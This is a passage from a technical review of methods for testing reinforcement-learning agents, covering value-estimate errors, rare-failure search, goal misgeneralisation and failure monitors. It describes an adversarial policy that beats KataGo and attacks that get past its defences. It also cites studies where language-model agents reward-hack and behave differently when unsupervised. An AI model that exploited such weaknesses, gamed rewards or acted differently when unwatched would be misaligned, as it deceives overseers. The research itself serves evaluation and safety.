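They first looked for signs that value networks memorise their training data. Let g(s) be the gradient of the network's value loss in state s, which indicates how to change the network's weights to improve the estimate there. The *stiffness* between two states is

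$$\rho(s,s') = \frac{g(s)\cdot g(s')}{\|g(s)\|\,\|g(s')\|}$$

If stiffness is close to 1, an update that improves one estimate also improves the other, and if it is negative, the update makes the other worse. In most of the 16 games, average stiffness fell as the number of training levels rose from 1 to 200. Moon and colleagues take this as a sign of more memorising, because total experience was fixed, so each level supplied less of it.

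They then tried two ways of limiting the value estimates in phasic policy gradient (PPG), an algorithm based on PPO that trains the policy and the value estimates in separate networks. One lowered the value network's discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995, and the other penalised large estimates. Each raised PPG's average score by 10 percentage points relative to PPO, in both training levels and new ones. But the value estimates were still biased when training ended.

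Much of this bias follows from the methods themselves. With their penalty weight of 0.05, the estimate with the lowest loss is the target divided by 1.05, about 5 percent too low. These shortfalls can accumulate because the targets include later estimates. Lowering the discount factor makes the network predict a different quantity. For example, a reward 200 steps away is worth 0.82 at γ = 0.999 but only 0.37 at γ = 0.995.

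Moon and colleagues' algorithm, delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG), updates the value network only once for every 32 rounds of policy training, using the data from all 32. Its value estimates were too low early in training because they lagged behind the improving policy, but they caught up in most games. In new levels, DCPG averaged 184.5 percent of PPO's score, compared with 160.3 percent for PPG.

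As in the experiment with frozen layers, much of DCPG's benefit seems to come from better features, which value error doesn't measure directly. The low value estimates may not have been the main cause. In DCPG, one network produces both the actions and the value estimates, so value training also shapes the features that the policy uses. The researchers built a version in which the delayed estimates still shaped these features, but a separate, normally trained value network calculated the advantages. This version scored 174.4 percent, keeping more than half of DCPG's improvement over PPG.

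These comparisons of predicted and actual returns cover only the initial states of training levels. A value network that is biased in those states could still be more accurate than other networks in new levels, so the results don't show that agents with a larger VEE in unfamiliar states play better.

### Value errors and policy errors in offline agents

An offline agent's own policy can take it into states that aren't in its training data. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) asked whether such agents do badly because their value estimates are poor, because training turns good estimates into a poor policy, or because the policy fails in new states.

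They used methods that finish training the value network before training the policy, which let them combine the same value-learning method with different ways of training the policy. One of these, advantage-weighted regression, imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those with high estimated values. Another adjusts the policy's actions in whatever direction raises the estimated value, while keeping them close to the recorded ones.

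The choice between weighted imitation and the alternative way of training the policy often affected scores more than the choice of value-learning method. For a simulated walking robot, the average score was 99 with weighted imitation and 191 with the alternative. Switching to a different value-learning method changed these scores only to 94 and 193. The exception was a maze task with rare rewards and long routes, where one value-learning method scored 0 however the policy was trained, and the other scored between 12 and 24.

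To study behaviour in new states, Park and colleagues compared the agents' actions with those of near-optimal expert policies in the training records, in held-back records, and in the states the agents visited when acting for themselves. They then let the agents continue learning from their own experience in six tasks. In many of these tasks, the agents' actions moved closer to the expert's only in the states the agents visited themselves. The distance from the expert in those states was also the best predictor of performance. This distance is an imperfect measure of error, since an agent that goes left round an obstacle where the expert goes right may do just as well.

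The value network could still be useful in those states. When Park and colleagues shifted each of the policy's actions slightly toward a higher estimated value, performance improved in many tasks without retraining. The network evidently contained information about better actions that the policy wasn't using. A low return in an unfamiliar state therefore doesn't show that an agent's value network is uninformative there.

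Wide coverage helped offline agents too. Park and colleagues recorded data in two tasks from experts with different amounts of noise in their actions. Agents trained on noisier data, which included worse actions but covered more states, generally did better.

### Value error as a predictor across training methods

The training method with the lowest value error may not produce the best-performing agent. In *A Closer Look at Offline RL Agents*, Fu, Wu and Boulet (2022) found that an offline agent can outperform others even when its value estimates are relatively inaccurate. Park and colleagues point out that this result comes only from simulated walking and running tasks, which are fairly easy.

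The link between lower error and better generalisation was clearest in Four Rooms, among DQNs that had all explored widely. DQNs choose actions using their value estimates, so errors can directly affect their behaviour. Even in Four Rooms, adding random moves to an ordinary DQN's data both raised the error and improved test performance. The link is weaker still when methods differ in how the policy uses the value estimates or in the features they learn. Value error in training states can help diagnose why a particular agent fails, but it is a poor basis for choosing between training methods. To make that choice, researchers need to measure returns in unfamiliar states. None of these studies compared training methods on VEE in unfamiliar states, so it is unknown whether that would predict generalisation better.

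## States chosen to expose a failure

Most of the results so far are averages over sampled states. An average can miss very rare failures, so researchers search for bad states instead of sampling them. A low average return also doesn't show whether the agent was helpless or competently pursuing something else. To find out what an agent is pursuing, researchers build states in which the intended goal and a likely substitute require different behaviour.

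### What 300 clean tests leave open

Suppose an agent gets a return of 100 from all but one in 10,000 states, and 0 from the rest. Its mean return is 99.99. A second agent that gets 99.9 from every state has a lower mean, so a ranking by mean return puts the flawed agent first. The failure also has little effect on average VEE. If the flawed agent's network predicts 100 everywhere, VEE is +100 in the bad states but only +0.01 on average.

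If an agent fails in 1 of every 10,000 states, a tester who draws 300 states at random has a 97 percent chance of seeing no failures (0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97). With 95 percent confidence, that result rules out only failure rates above about 1 percent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), which is a hundred times the true rate. The tester would need about 30,000 states to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

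*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car whose maker decides that one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The maker would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is worth deploying.

Rare failures are also hard to find in simulation. Uesato and colleagues trained humanoid robots to stand, using fewer than 300,000 episodes. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 test episodes. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall, a tester would need to run more episodes than the training used.

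### Learning where to look

Their remedy is a second network that predicts the probability of failure from each starting state. The finished agent fails too rarely to supply enough examples, so they trained this network on records from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. The tester draws a batch of starting states, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats until the agent fails. All the states come from the usual starting distribution, so any failure could also occur in ordinary use.

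The table shows the expected number of episodes before the first failure for the median of five agents. In the driving task, a failure is any collision with a wall.

| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

For the median agent, the search needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing to find a failure in the driving task, and 3,100 times fewer on the humanoid. A simpler method, which reran the starting states that had led to failures in training, also often beat random testing. But it found no failures for one humanoid agent, which had apparently learned to handle those starting states while still failing from others.

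Finding a failure quickly doesn't show how common failures are, because the tester has deliberately oversampled difficult states. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each failure by how much more or less often its starting state would come up naturally:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the agent failed from state $x_i$ and 0 otherwise, p is the natural probability of the state, and q is its probability under the tester's sampling. Suppose 1 percent of states are difficult, and the agent fails in 1 percent of those and nowhere else, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester who draws 500 of 1,000 test states from the difficult group can expect 5 failures, each with a weight p/q of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is then 5 × 0.02/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the overall rate. Random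 testing would need about 50,000 states to produce 5 failures.

The weighted method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 percent confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. In the driving task, the figures were 750 and 11,000. Both methods were also used to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The version chosen using the weighted method was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

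This method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If a new kind of failure appears late in training, the predictor may rate the states that cause it as safe. The tester will then rarely try them, and the estimated failure rate will probably be too low.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Researchers searching for failures have found the most striking ones in the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Its network proposes moves and estimates the probability of winning. The program usually combines this with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better when it examines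 more positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human when it examines more than 128 positions per move.

An adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network but had no access to the weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

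| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

In the first row, KataGo had a rule against passing too early, which Wang and colleagues had added to block an earlier attack. At 10 million positions, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

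The adversary loses to amateur Go players. It beats KataGo by leading it into forming a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the adversary's games and won 14 out of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

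These positions are legal, and an ordinary player can create them, but testers were unlikely to find them by chance. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, apparently without discovering the weakness. Wang and colleagues also tried simple hand-written attacks, such as random moves around the edge of the board, and none worked well once KataGo examined even four positions per move.

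### What KataGo predicted before it lost

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimated probability of winning was above 99 percent. This estimate then fell sharply, often one move before the adversary captured the ring. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, VEE was about +0.99 for much of the game, close to its maximum of +1.

The earlier attack, which got KataGo's network to pass when the rules awarded the adversary more territory, gives a more exact figure. In 250 games, after its last move, KataGo always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent, but it won only 3 games (1.2 percent), so average VEE was at least +0.98. On average, the network predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move from losing by 86. The adversary's network estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6 percent, close to the true 98.8 percent, so a neural network can learn to judge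 these positions.

KataGo learned its estimates from games against itself. An opponent is part of a player's environment, so a new opponent is arguably a change of rules in Witty and colleagues' sense, and the estimate might have been a reasonable forecast of a game against another copy of KataGo. To check whether KataGo had misjudged the board itself, the Go expert went through ten lost games and found the last position in each where the optimal value was a win for KataGo, meaning that it could still have won with the best play on both sides. KataGo played a losing move in all ten. When it searched 500,000 positions instead of the original 1,600, it found a winning move in 8 of the 10. KataGo also lost games in which it searched a million positions per move, and in five positions from those games it still chose a losing move after searching a billion.

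The adversary's 97 percent win rate overstates how often KataGo fails in ordinary use, where almost nobody plays this way. Using importance weights to estimate the ordinary failure rate would require knowing roughly how often opponents will try the attack, which depends on how many people know about it.

### Defences that worked until the next search

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions that arise during the ring attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47 percent of 400 games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

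In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in more depth. The first was the developers' own, which by then had run for much longer. A retrained ring attack won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 positions per move. A new attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, won 91 percent at 512 positions per move. The developers added positions from both attacks to the training games, but another version of the ring attack won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 positions per move.

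The second defence alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but the next adversary in the series won 42 percent of games at 65,536 positions per move. A separately trained adversary, which used less than 5 percent of the defended network's training computation, won 81 percent at 512 positions but only 4 percent at 4,096. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which doesn't build up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. The transformer version lost 78 percent of its games to a ring attack.

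These versions of the ring attack look much alike to a human player and are about equally easy to stop. The networks learned to handle the versions they had trained on but remained vulnerable to others. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack is easy, so once developers train on a published set of failures, a good score on that set is weak evidence of how the agent will do against a new search.

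A search that finds nothing is similarly hard to interpret, because the agent may be sound or the search may have been weak. Tseng and colleagues therefore treat the computation needed to train a winning adversary as a measure of robustness. By this measure the defences helped somewhat, since successful attacks required more computation.

Similar gaps between ordinary and worst-case strength appear in other games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents for a digital card game, closely matched when they played each other, were 28 points apart against a learner trained to beat them. The learner had only one training run per agent, so luck may account for part of the gap. Training an opponent is also slow. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that avoids this training by searching directly for game settings in which an agent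 does badly and keeping a varied collection of them.

### The coin in CoinRun

An agent can also fail in an unfamiliar state because it is good at pursuing something its designers didn't intend, whereas KataGo played to win but misjudged the board. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure in deep reinforcement learning. In goal misgeneralisation, as the paper calls it, the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but earns little reward because it acts as if it were pursuing a different goal.

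Langosco and colleagues' main example uses CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. In the original game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

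The training reward was correct, but "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so more levels of the same kind would not have distinguished the two goals. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in only 2 percent of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often, and moving it in more levels reduced the misses further.

An agent may touch the coin by accident because it lies on the agent's route, so the researchers measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end touched a visible coin somewhat more often than that, so they were not completely indifferent to it.

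Other environments gave similar results. Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. In a maze where only opening chests earned a reward, there were twice as many chests as keys during training. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents took detours to collect keys they could never use.

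### A critic and a policy with different goals

To find out what the CoinRun agent's critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues also compared its output for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The critic gave much higher values near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. A policy with the same goal should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the policy had learned to move right, and neither had learned to value the coin. A tester who looked only at the critic would have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall.

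The researchers didn't compare the critic's estimates with the rewards that followed, but VEE is probably strongly positive when the agent has run past the coin and reached the end wall. The critic gives that state a high value, and the agent will probably collect nothing.

### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

An agent that can't play would produce the same figures. Suppose the coin is on a ledge halfway through a level, and the best policy would collect 10, ignoring the discount. One agent gets stuck at the first obstacle, while another runs skilfully to the end but misses the coin. Both critics predict 9 at the start, and both agents collect 0.

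| | Stuck agent | Agent that runs to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 0 | 0 |
| VEE | +9 | +9 |
| Reaches the end of the level | No | Yes |
| Return if reaching the end paid 10 | 0 | 10 |

Return and VEE are identical for the two agents, so the tester needs other evidence, most simply a record of what happened in each run. Langosco and colleagues counted how often agents died or got stuck separately from how often they reached the end without the coin. The tester can also make a change that affects only ability and compare the results. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate a failure of ability by altering the contrast of the agent's image, which corrupts what the agent sees but leaves the coin where it was.

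A tester who suspects that the agent is pursuing a particular substitute goal can also score the same rollouts with a reward for that goal, as in the last row of the table. This is TAR with a different reward function. The method requires a good guess about the goal, and several guesses may fit the agent's behavior. For example, "go right" and "go to the wall" both describe what the CoinRun agent does until the wall becomes permeable.

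Langosco and colleagues propose a more general test that compares two explanations of an agent's path τ. The first is that the agent was heading for some goal, with the probability of the path averaged over all the goals under consideration:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

Here η(R) is the prior weight of goal R. The second explanation is that the agent followed a simple fixed rule for reacting to what it saw, and the probability for this explanation is an average over such rules. If the return is low but the first probability is higher than the second, the test classifies the failure as goal misgeneralisation. On scripted paths in a 20-by-20 gridworld, the test gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a path that went efficiently to the wrong cell, and 0.07 to one that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. The sums become impractical to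 compute in large environments, and someone still has to list the possible goals.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 PPO agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Some agents trained on one target and others on two in succession. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects and running 100 episodes per pair. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps. An agent that consistently goes to the wrong object can still navigate, but one that usually reaches neither has probably lost that ability.

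To test whether each agent's choices were consistent, the researchers gave every object a score for that agent, so that the difference between two scores predicted which object it would prefer. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs. The agents' behaviour was therefore far from random, even with combinations of objects they had never seen. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour did. Agents that had trained on a second target also kept some preference for features of the first, even when those features no longer brought any reward. Two agents with the same final task can therefore behave differently in unfamiliar states because of what they learned earlier, and their return on that task may not reveal the difference.

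### Training on the states with the most regret

Levels that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute may be too rare in training to affect what the agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding them by searching for levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible return from the start of a level and the agent's return. Witty and colleagues' β condition limits the same quantity.

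Ordinary training maximises average return. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese, returns lie between 0 and 1, the cheese is in the corner in 99 percent of mazes, and training stops when the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of the other mazes, or 0.01 on average overall, so training may stop there. If the cheese is somewhere else in nearly every maze after deployment, the mouse will nearly always fail. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that when the share of levels that separate the intended goal from a substitute is no larger than the training tolerance, a policy that pursues the substitute can count as good enough. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

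Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across levels. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so this minimum is zero. A policy within 0.01 of the minimum therefore averages at most 0.01 regret under any mixture of levels, including one where the cheese is never in the corner. The guarantee covers only the levels available to the search. It also weakens if the agent can't see everything it needs, because then even the best policy has some regret.

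Regret is a better target for a search than low return or high VEE. A search for low return will find levels where the cheese is walled off and no policy could succeed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that, for this reason, training on the levels with the lowest return can leave goal misgeneralisation in place. A search for high VEE will find failures where the critic predicts success, as KataGo's did, but it will miss failures that the critic correctly predicts. However, calculating regret requires the best possible return, the same reference point that TAR lacks.

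The experiments used three gridworlds: one with cheese usually in the corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and one with keys and chests. With ordinary training on random levels, agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner and keys mazes unless about 10 percent of training levels separated the two goals. In the dish maze, 1 percent was enough. The agents that pursued the wrong goal still earned high returns when scored on that goal, which confirms that they had kept their abilities.

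The regret-based methods store levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train on them. In the corner maze, all of these methods produced agents that pursued the cheese when only 1 percent of the underlying levels separated the goals. The most advanced method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. When the researchers supplied the exact best return for each level, ACCEL performed well in all three gridworlds at every nonzero share of such levels they tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

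The researchers also tested using the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level as an estimate of the best possible return. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys maze. An agent seldom earns a high return by luck in a level with few chests, so the estimate was too low in these levels, which mattered most, and made regret look small.

Searching for states where an agent fails can improve tests as well as training. *No Regrets* (2024) scores agents on the worst fraction of a large set of levels, a compromise between the average and the single worst case. In small gridworld mazes, most training methods performed similarly on a standard hand-designed test, but one was clearly better on the worst levels.

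### When a low return means harm

An agent that runs past a coin or loses at Go harms nobody. Regret measures how much better the agent could have done, so it can be large even when the agent has done some good. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that the agent's result should be compared with the *baseline value*, meaning what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. An agent does harm only if its result falls below this baseline.

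A second reference point, the *orthogonal value*, is used to measure how bad the harm is. It is the value of an outcome unrelated to what people want, such as a random arrangement of the world. It is usually far below the baseline, because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves. The closer an outcome is to the orthogonal value, the more of that work the agent has undone.

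Suppose the best possible value is 100, the baseline is 60 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 70 falls 30 short of the optimum but leaves people better off. One that achieves 58 does slight harm, such as knocking over a vase. One that achieves 5 destroys most of the baseline value. If a tester reports only the shortfalls from the optimum, which are 30, 42 and 95, readers can't tell where harm begins.

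These values are what people care about, which the training reward may not capture. Harm lowers the return only if the reward function penalizes it. If a cleaning robot's reward depends only on how much dust it collects, its TAR is the same whether or not it breaks the vase.

Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralisation lowers the agent's score on the training reward, whereas reward hacking doesn't. TAR can therefore detect goal misgeneralisation but may miss reward hacking.

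*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) gives each test environment a reward that the agent sees and a performance score that it doesn't. The hidden score covers both the task and the safety of the agent's behaviour, so the gap between the two can be measured. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) ran agents based on language models in these environments and found large differences between the reward and the hidden score.

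| Environment | What it tests | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | Whether the agent behaves differently when nobody is watching | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Sokoban | Whether the agent avoids irreversible side effects | 32.3 | 22.8 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Whether the agent lets people interrupt it | −1.6 | 41.3 |

The visible reward made the agents look better than they were in the first two environments and much worse than they were in the third. The benchmark also includes robustness problems, where the two scores are the same by design. These are the only problems in which the agent's ordinary return also measures its safety.

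A tester can compute TAR with a separate reward that penalises harm, even if the agent never trained on it. VEE cannot use a separate reward, because the critic predicts only the reward it learned from. Someone still has to write the separate reward and make sure it is correct in the states where a search has found strange behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is reliable in such rare situations, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong there.

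## Value estimates as warnings, and the critics of language models

A tester can run an agent many times from the same state, but a deployed agent goes through each situation once. Calculating VEE requires the true return, which nobody knows until the run is over, when it is too late to step in. Often the return remains unknown even then, because, as *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) points out, the reward is usually not accessible after deployment. A monitor that has to warn people or hand control to a safer program must therefore rely on information available during the run.

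### What a monitor can read

The simplest signal is the value estimate. An engineer runs the agent in normal conditions, records its estimates, and chooses a threshold that the estimates rarely fall below. A monitor then raises an alarm whenever an estimate is below the threshold. This works only if the estimate drops before a failure and stays up otherwise. KataGo's estimate often stayed high until one move before the capture. In relay evaluation, the critics' estimates also dropped in states that the robots handled well.

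Another signal is disagreement. The engineer trains several critics that start from different random weights. In familiar states, the training data pull them towards the same answer, while elsewhere each one extrapolates in its own way. If N critics give estimates with mean μ and variance σ², their average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat q_i - q_\pi\right)^2 = \sigma^2 + \left(\mu - q_\pi\right)^2$$

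The monitor can calculate the variance but not the second term, which requires the true value. Suppose five critics predict 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2 in a state where the agent will collect a return of 1. Their variance is only 0.02, but their average squared error is 49.02. Strong disagreement shows that at least some of the critics are wrong, but critics that agree may all be making the same mistake.

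A detector of unfamiliar inputs doesn't use value estimates. It might measure the distance from the current state to the nearest state in the training records, or predict the next state with a learned model of the environment and treat a large prediction error as a sign that something has changed.

### Detecting a change and preventing an accident

Haider and colleagues tested whether such detectors make an agent safer. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target, then changed the task in five ways without retraining the arm. They counted a drop as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from a height of more than 10 cm. Each row of the results table covers 100 runs.

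| Condition | Successes | Runs with a dangerous drop | Drops that stopping the arm could have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99 | 0 | – |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 |
| Box near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 | 11 |
| Box that moves by itself | 44 | 68 | 27 |

To fill the last column, the researchers recreated each run that had ended in a drop and stopped the arm one step before the drop, then two steps, and so on until the drop no longer happened. On average, they had to stop the arm 10 to 20 steps ahead, depending on the change. For the moving box, stopping the arm, however early, would have prevented only 27 of the 68 drops, so even a perfect alarm is of little use there without a better fallback than stopping.

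They compared three detectors. One measured the distance to the nearest training state, one predicted several steps ahead from the recent sequence of states, and one predicted the next state from the current state and action. All three did well by the usual standard. Given a random moment from a normal run and another from an altered run, each scored the altered one higher about 90 percent of the time.

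They did much worse as alarms. On average over the five changes, they warned in time of 52 to 65 percent of the dangerous drops, but they also went off in 81 to 85 percent of the cases that needed no warning. Under the usual standard, a flag at any moment of an altered run counts as correct, even if the box has already fallen or the run is one of the 89 in which the arm succeeded with a box near the edge.

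Some changes are hard to detect early. The arm's inputs describe position and movement, so a heavy box looks normal until the arm tries to lift it. The detector that compared single states gave a timely warning for only 10 percent of the drops with the heavy box, and the one that predicted the next state did so for 43 percent.

The choice of threshold also affects how often normal runs set off false alarms. Haider and colleagues set theirs so that 99 percent of normal steps would pass. If steps were independent, 39 percent of normal 50-step runs would still set off at least one alarm (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The real share is probably lower because neighbouring steps resemble each other, but a small error rate per step can still add up to a troublesome one over a whole run.

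Haider and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection is "overly sensitive but not very specific". Unfamiliar states are often harmless, and the detector does not distinguish them from dangerous ones. A value estimate might help because it concerns the outcome. The arm's training algorithm used critics, so researchers could replay the same runs and check whether low or conflicting value estimates separate the dangerous cases from the harmless ones. Haider and colleagues did not test this.

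### Disagreement as a gate before deployment

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between critics to decide whether a robot is ready for use. Domain randomisation means training in a simulator whose physical settings vary, in the hope that the real world falls within the range. The usual way to find out whether the range was wide enough is to try the robot in the real world, which can be dangerous.

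The method trains the critics to give similar value estimates in the normal simulator and different ones outside it. On data from the normal simulator, each critic learns from ordinary one-step updates. On data from a modified simulator, such as one with a randomised body mass, an extra term in the training loss pushes each critic's estimate away from its one-step target. Because the critics start from different random weights, their estimates should move in different directions, but the extra term doesn't guarantee this.

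The researchers then compute the critics' variance on a small set of records from the place where the robot will work. If the variance is above a threshold, they widen the range of masses, train further and check again. They deploy the robot only when the variance is below the threshold.

They tried this on a real four-legged robot, ANYmal-D, using ten runs recorded under a safe default policy. After training with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the body, the policy walked stably in simulation, but the critics' variance was too high for it to be approved. Further training with up to 3 kg brought the variance low enough for approval. The robot then walked for 60 seconds on each of three surfaces and carried a 3 kg load without failing. These trials used only the approved policy, so they don't show that the rejected one would have fallen.

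In a simulated robot with altered mass, the critics' variance fell over three rounds of training while the return rose. Danesh and colleagues take this as evidence that variance can stand in for performance. But each round of wider training could lower the variance and raise the return independently, so the correlation doesn't show that the critics disagree in the states where the agent fails. The method also depends on the records being representative, as Danesh and colleagues acknowledge, but the records come from a different policy, and the new policy may take the robot into states they don't contain. The method varies only one physical setting at a time.

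### How far values can move when the environment changes

The same paper bounds the change in an agent's true values. Let φ be a physical setting during training, such as mass, and φ′ the same setting in use. For a fixed policy,

$$\left|q_{\varphi}(s,a) - q_{\varphi'}(s,a)\right| \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,L\,\left|\varphi - \varphi'\right|$$

L is larger if the setting strongly affects how the robot moves, or if rewards and values differ sharply between neighbouring states. At γ = 0.99, the first factor is 99. If L is 0.5 per kilogram, one extra kilogram could change a true value by up to 49.5, about half the highest possible return when no reward exceeds 1. If the critic was within 2 of the true value in the training environment, its VEE in the new one could be as large as 51.5. The bound also assumes that movements change smoothly with the setting, which Danesh and colleagues note can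 fail when the robot touches the ground.

They also state a lower bound, under which any change in the setting must change the values by some minimum amount. The proof doesn't support this bound because it treats an upper limit as a lower one. A counterexample is a robot that always takes the same action and whose reward depends only on its action. Changing the robot's weight doesn't change its return.

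The critics' estimates may stay the same even when the true values change. The critics' inputs include the robot's state and action but not its mass, so a heavier body can affect the estimates only by leading the robot into different states.

### Testing the critic of a language model

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, often on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The state is the problem plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no discount, so the true value of an unfinished solution is the probability that the model will solve the problem. TAR equals this probability, which removes the mismatches of scale that complicate VEE elsewhere. A problem that was not in training is an unreachable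 state, because nothing the model writes can change the question.

Rollouts are easy to run with language models because a tester can stop a solution midway and feed the partial text back to the model to finish many times. The tester then compares the share of correct completions with the critic's prediction.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, compared the critic's predictions with the success rate of 256 completions sampled from each step of a solution, which has a standard error of at most 0.03. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 0.05 of the sampled rate. For their largest model, DeepSeekMath 7B, trained with PPO on competition mathematics, few predictions were accurate at the start of training and about 65 percent were accurate by the end. The critic often gave high values to solutions that were almost certain to fail, and low values to solutions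 that were almost certain to succeed.

The critic was even worse at comparing steps. Given five possible next steps sampled from the same point, it picked the best one about as often as chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the opening steps resemble the training data closely enough for the critic to rely on memory, while later steps vary too much. All of these states came from the model's own solutions, so the critic was unreliable even without unusual inputs.

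The standard check, explained variance, had not revealed the problem. It measures how much of the variation in returns a critic accounts for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9, a good score. A critic can probably score well by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

A more recent benchmark supports the same conclusion. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a PPO critic for a small model and tested it on about 5,000 unfinished solutions. On new data, the critic's average absolute error was 0.161 or 0.169, depending on a training setting. Using the model's average success rate on each problem as the estimate for every step gave an error of 0.164, and the critic's predictions were nearly identical to that average. Some of the error is noise, because each reference value came from only 20 completions, which alone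 could produce an average error of up to about 0.09. But the noise affects both methods, so it doesn't explain why the critic was no better.

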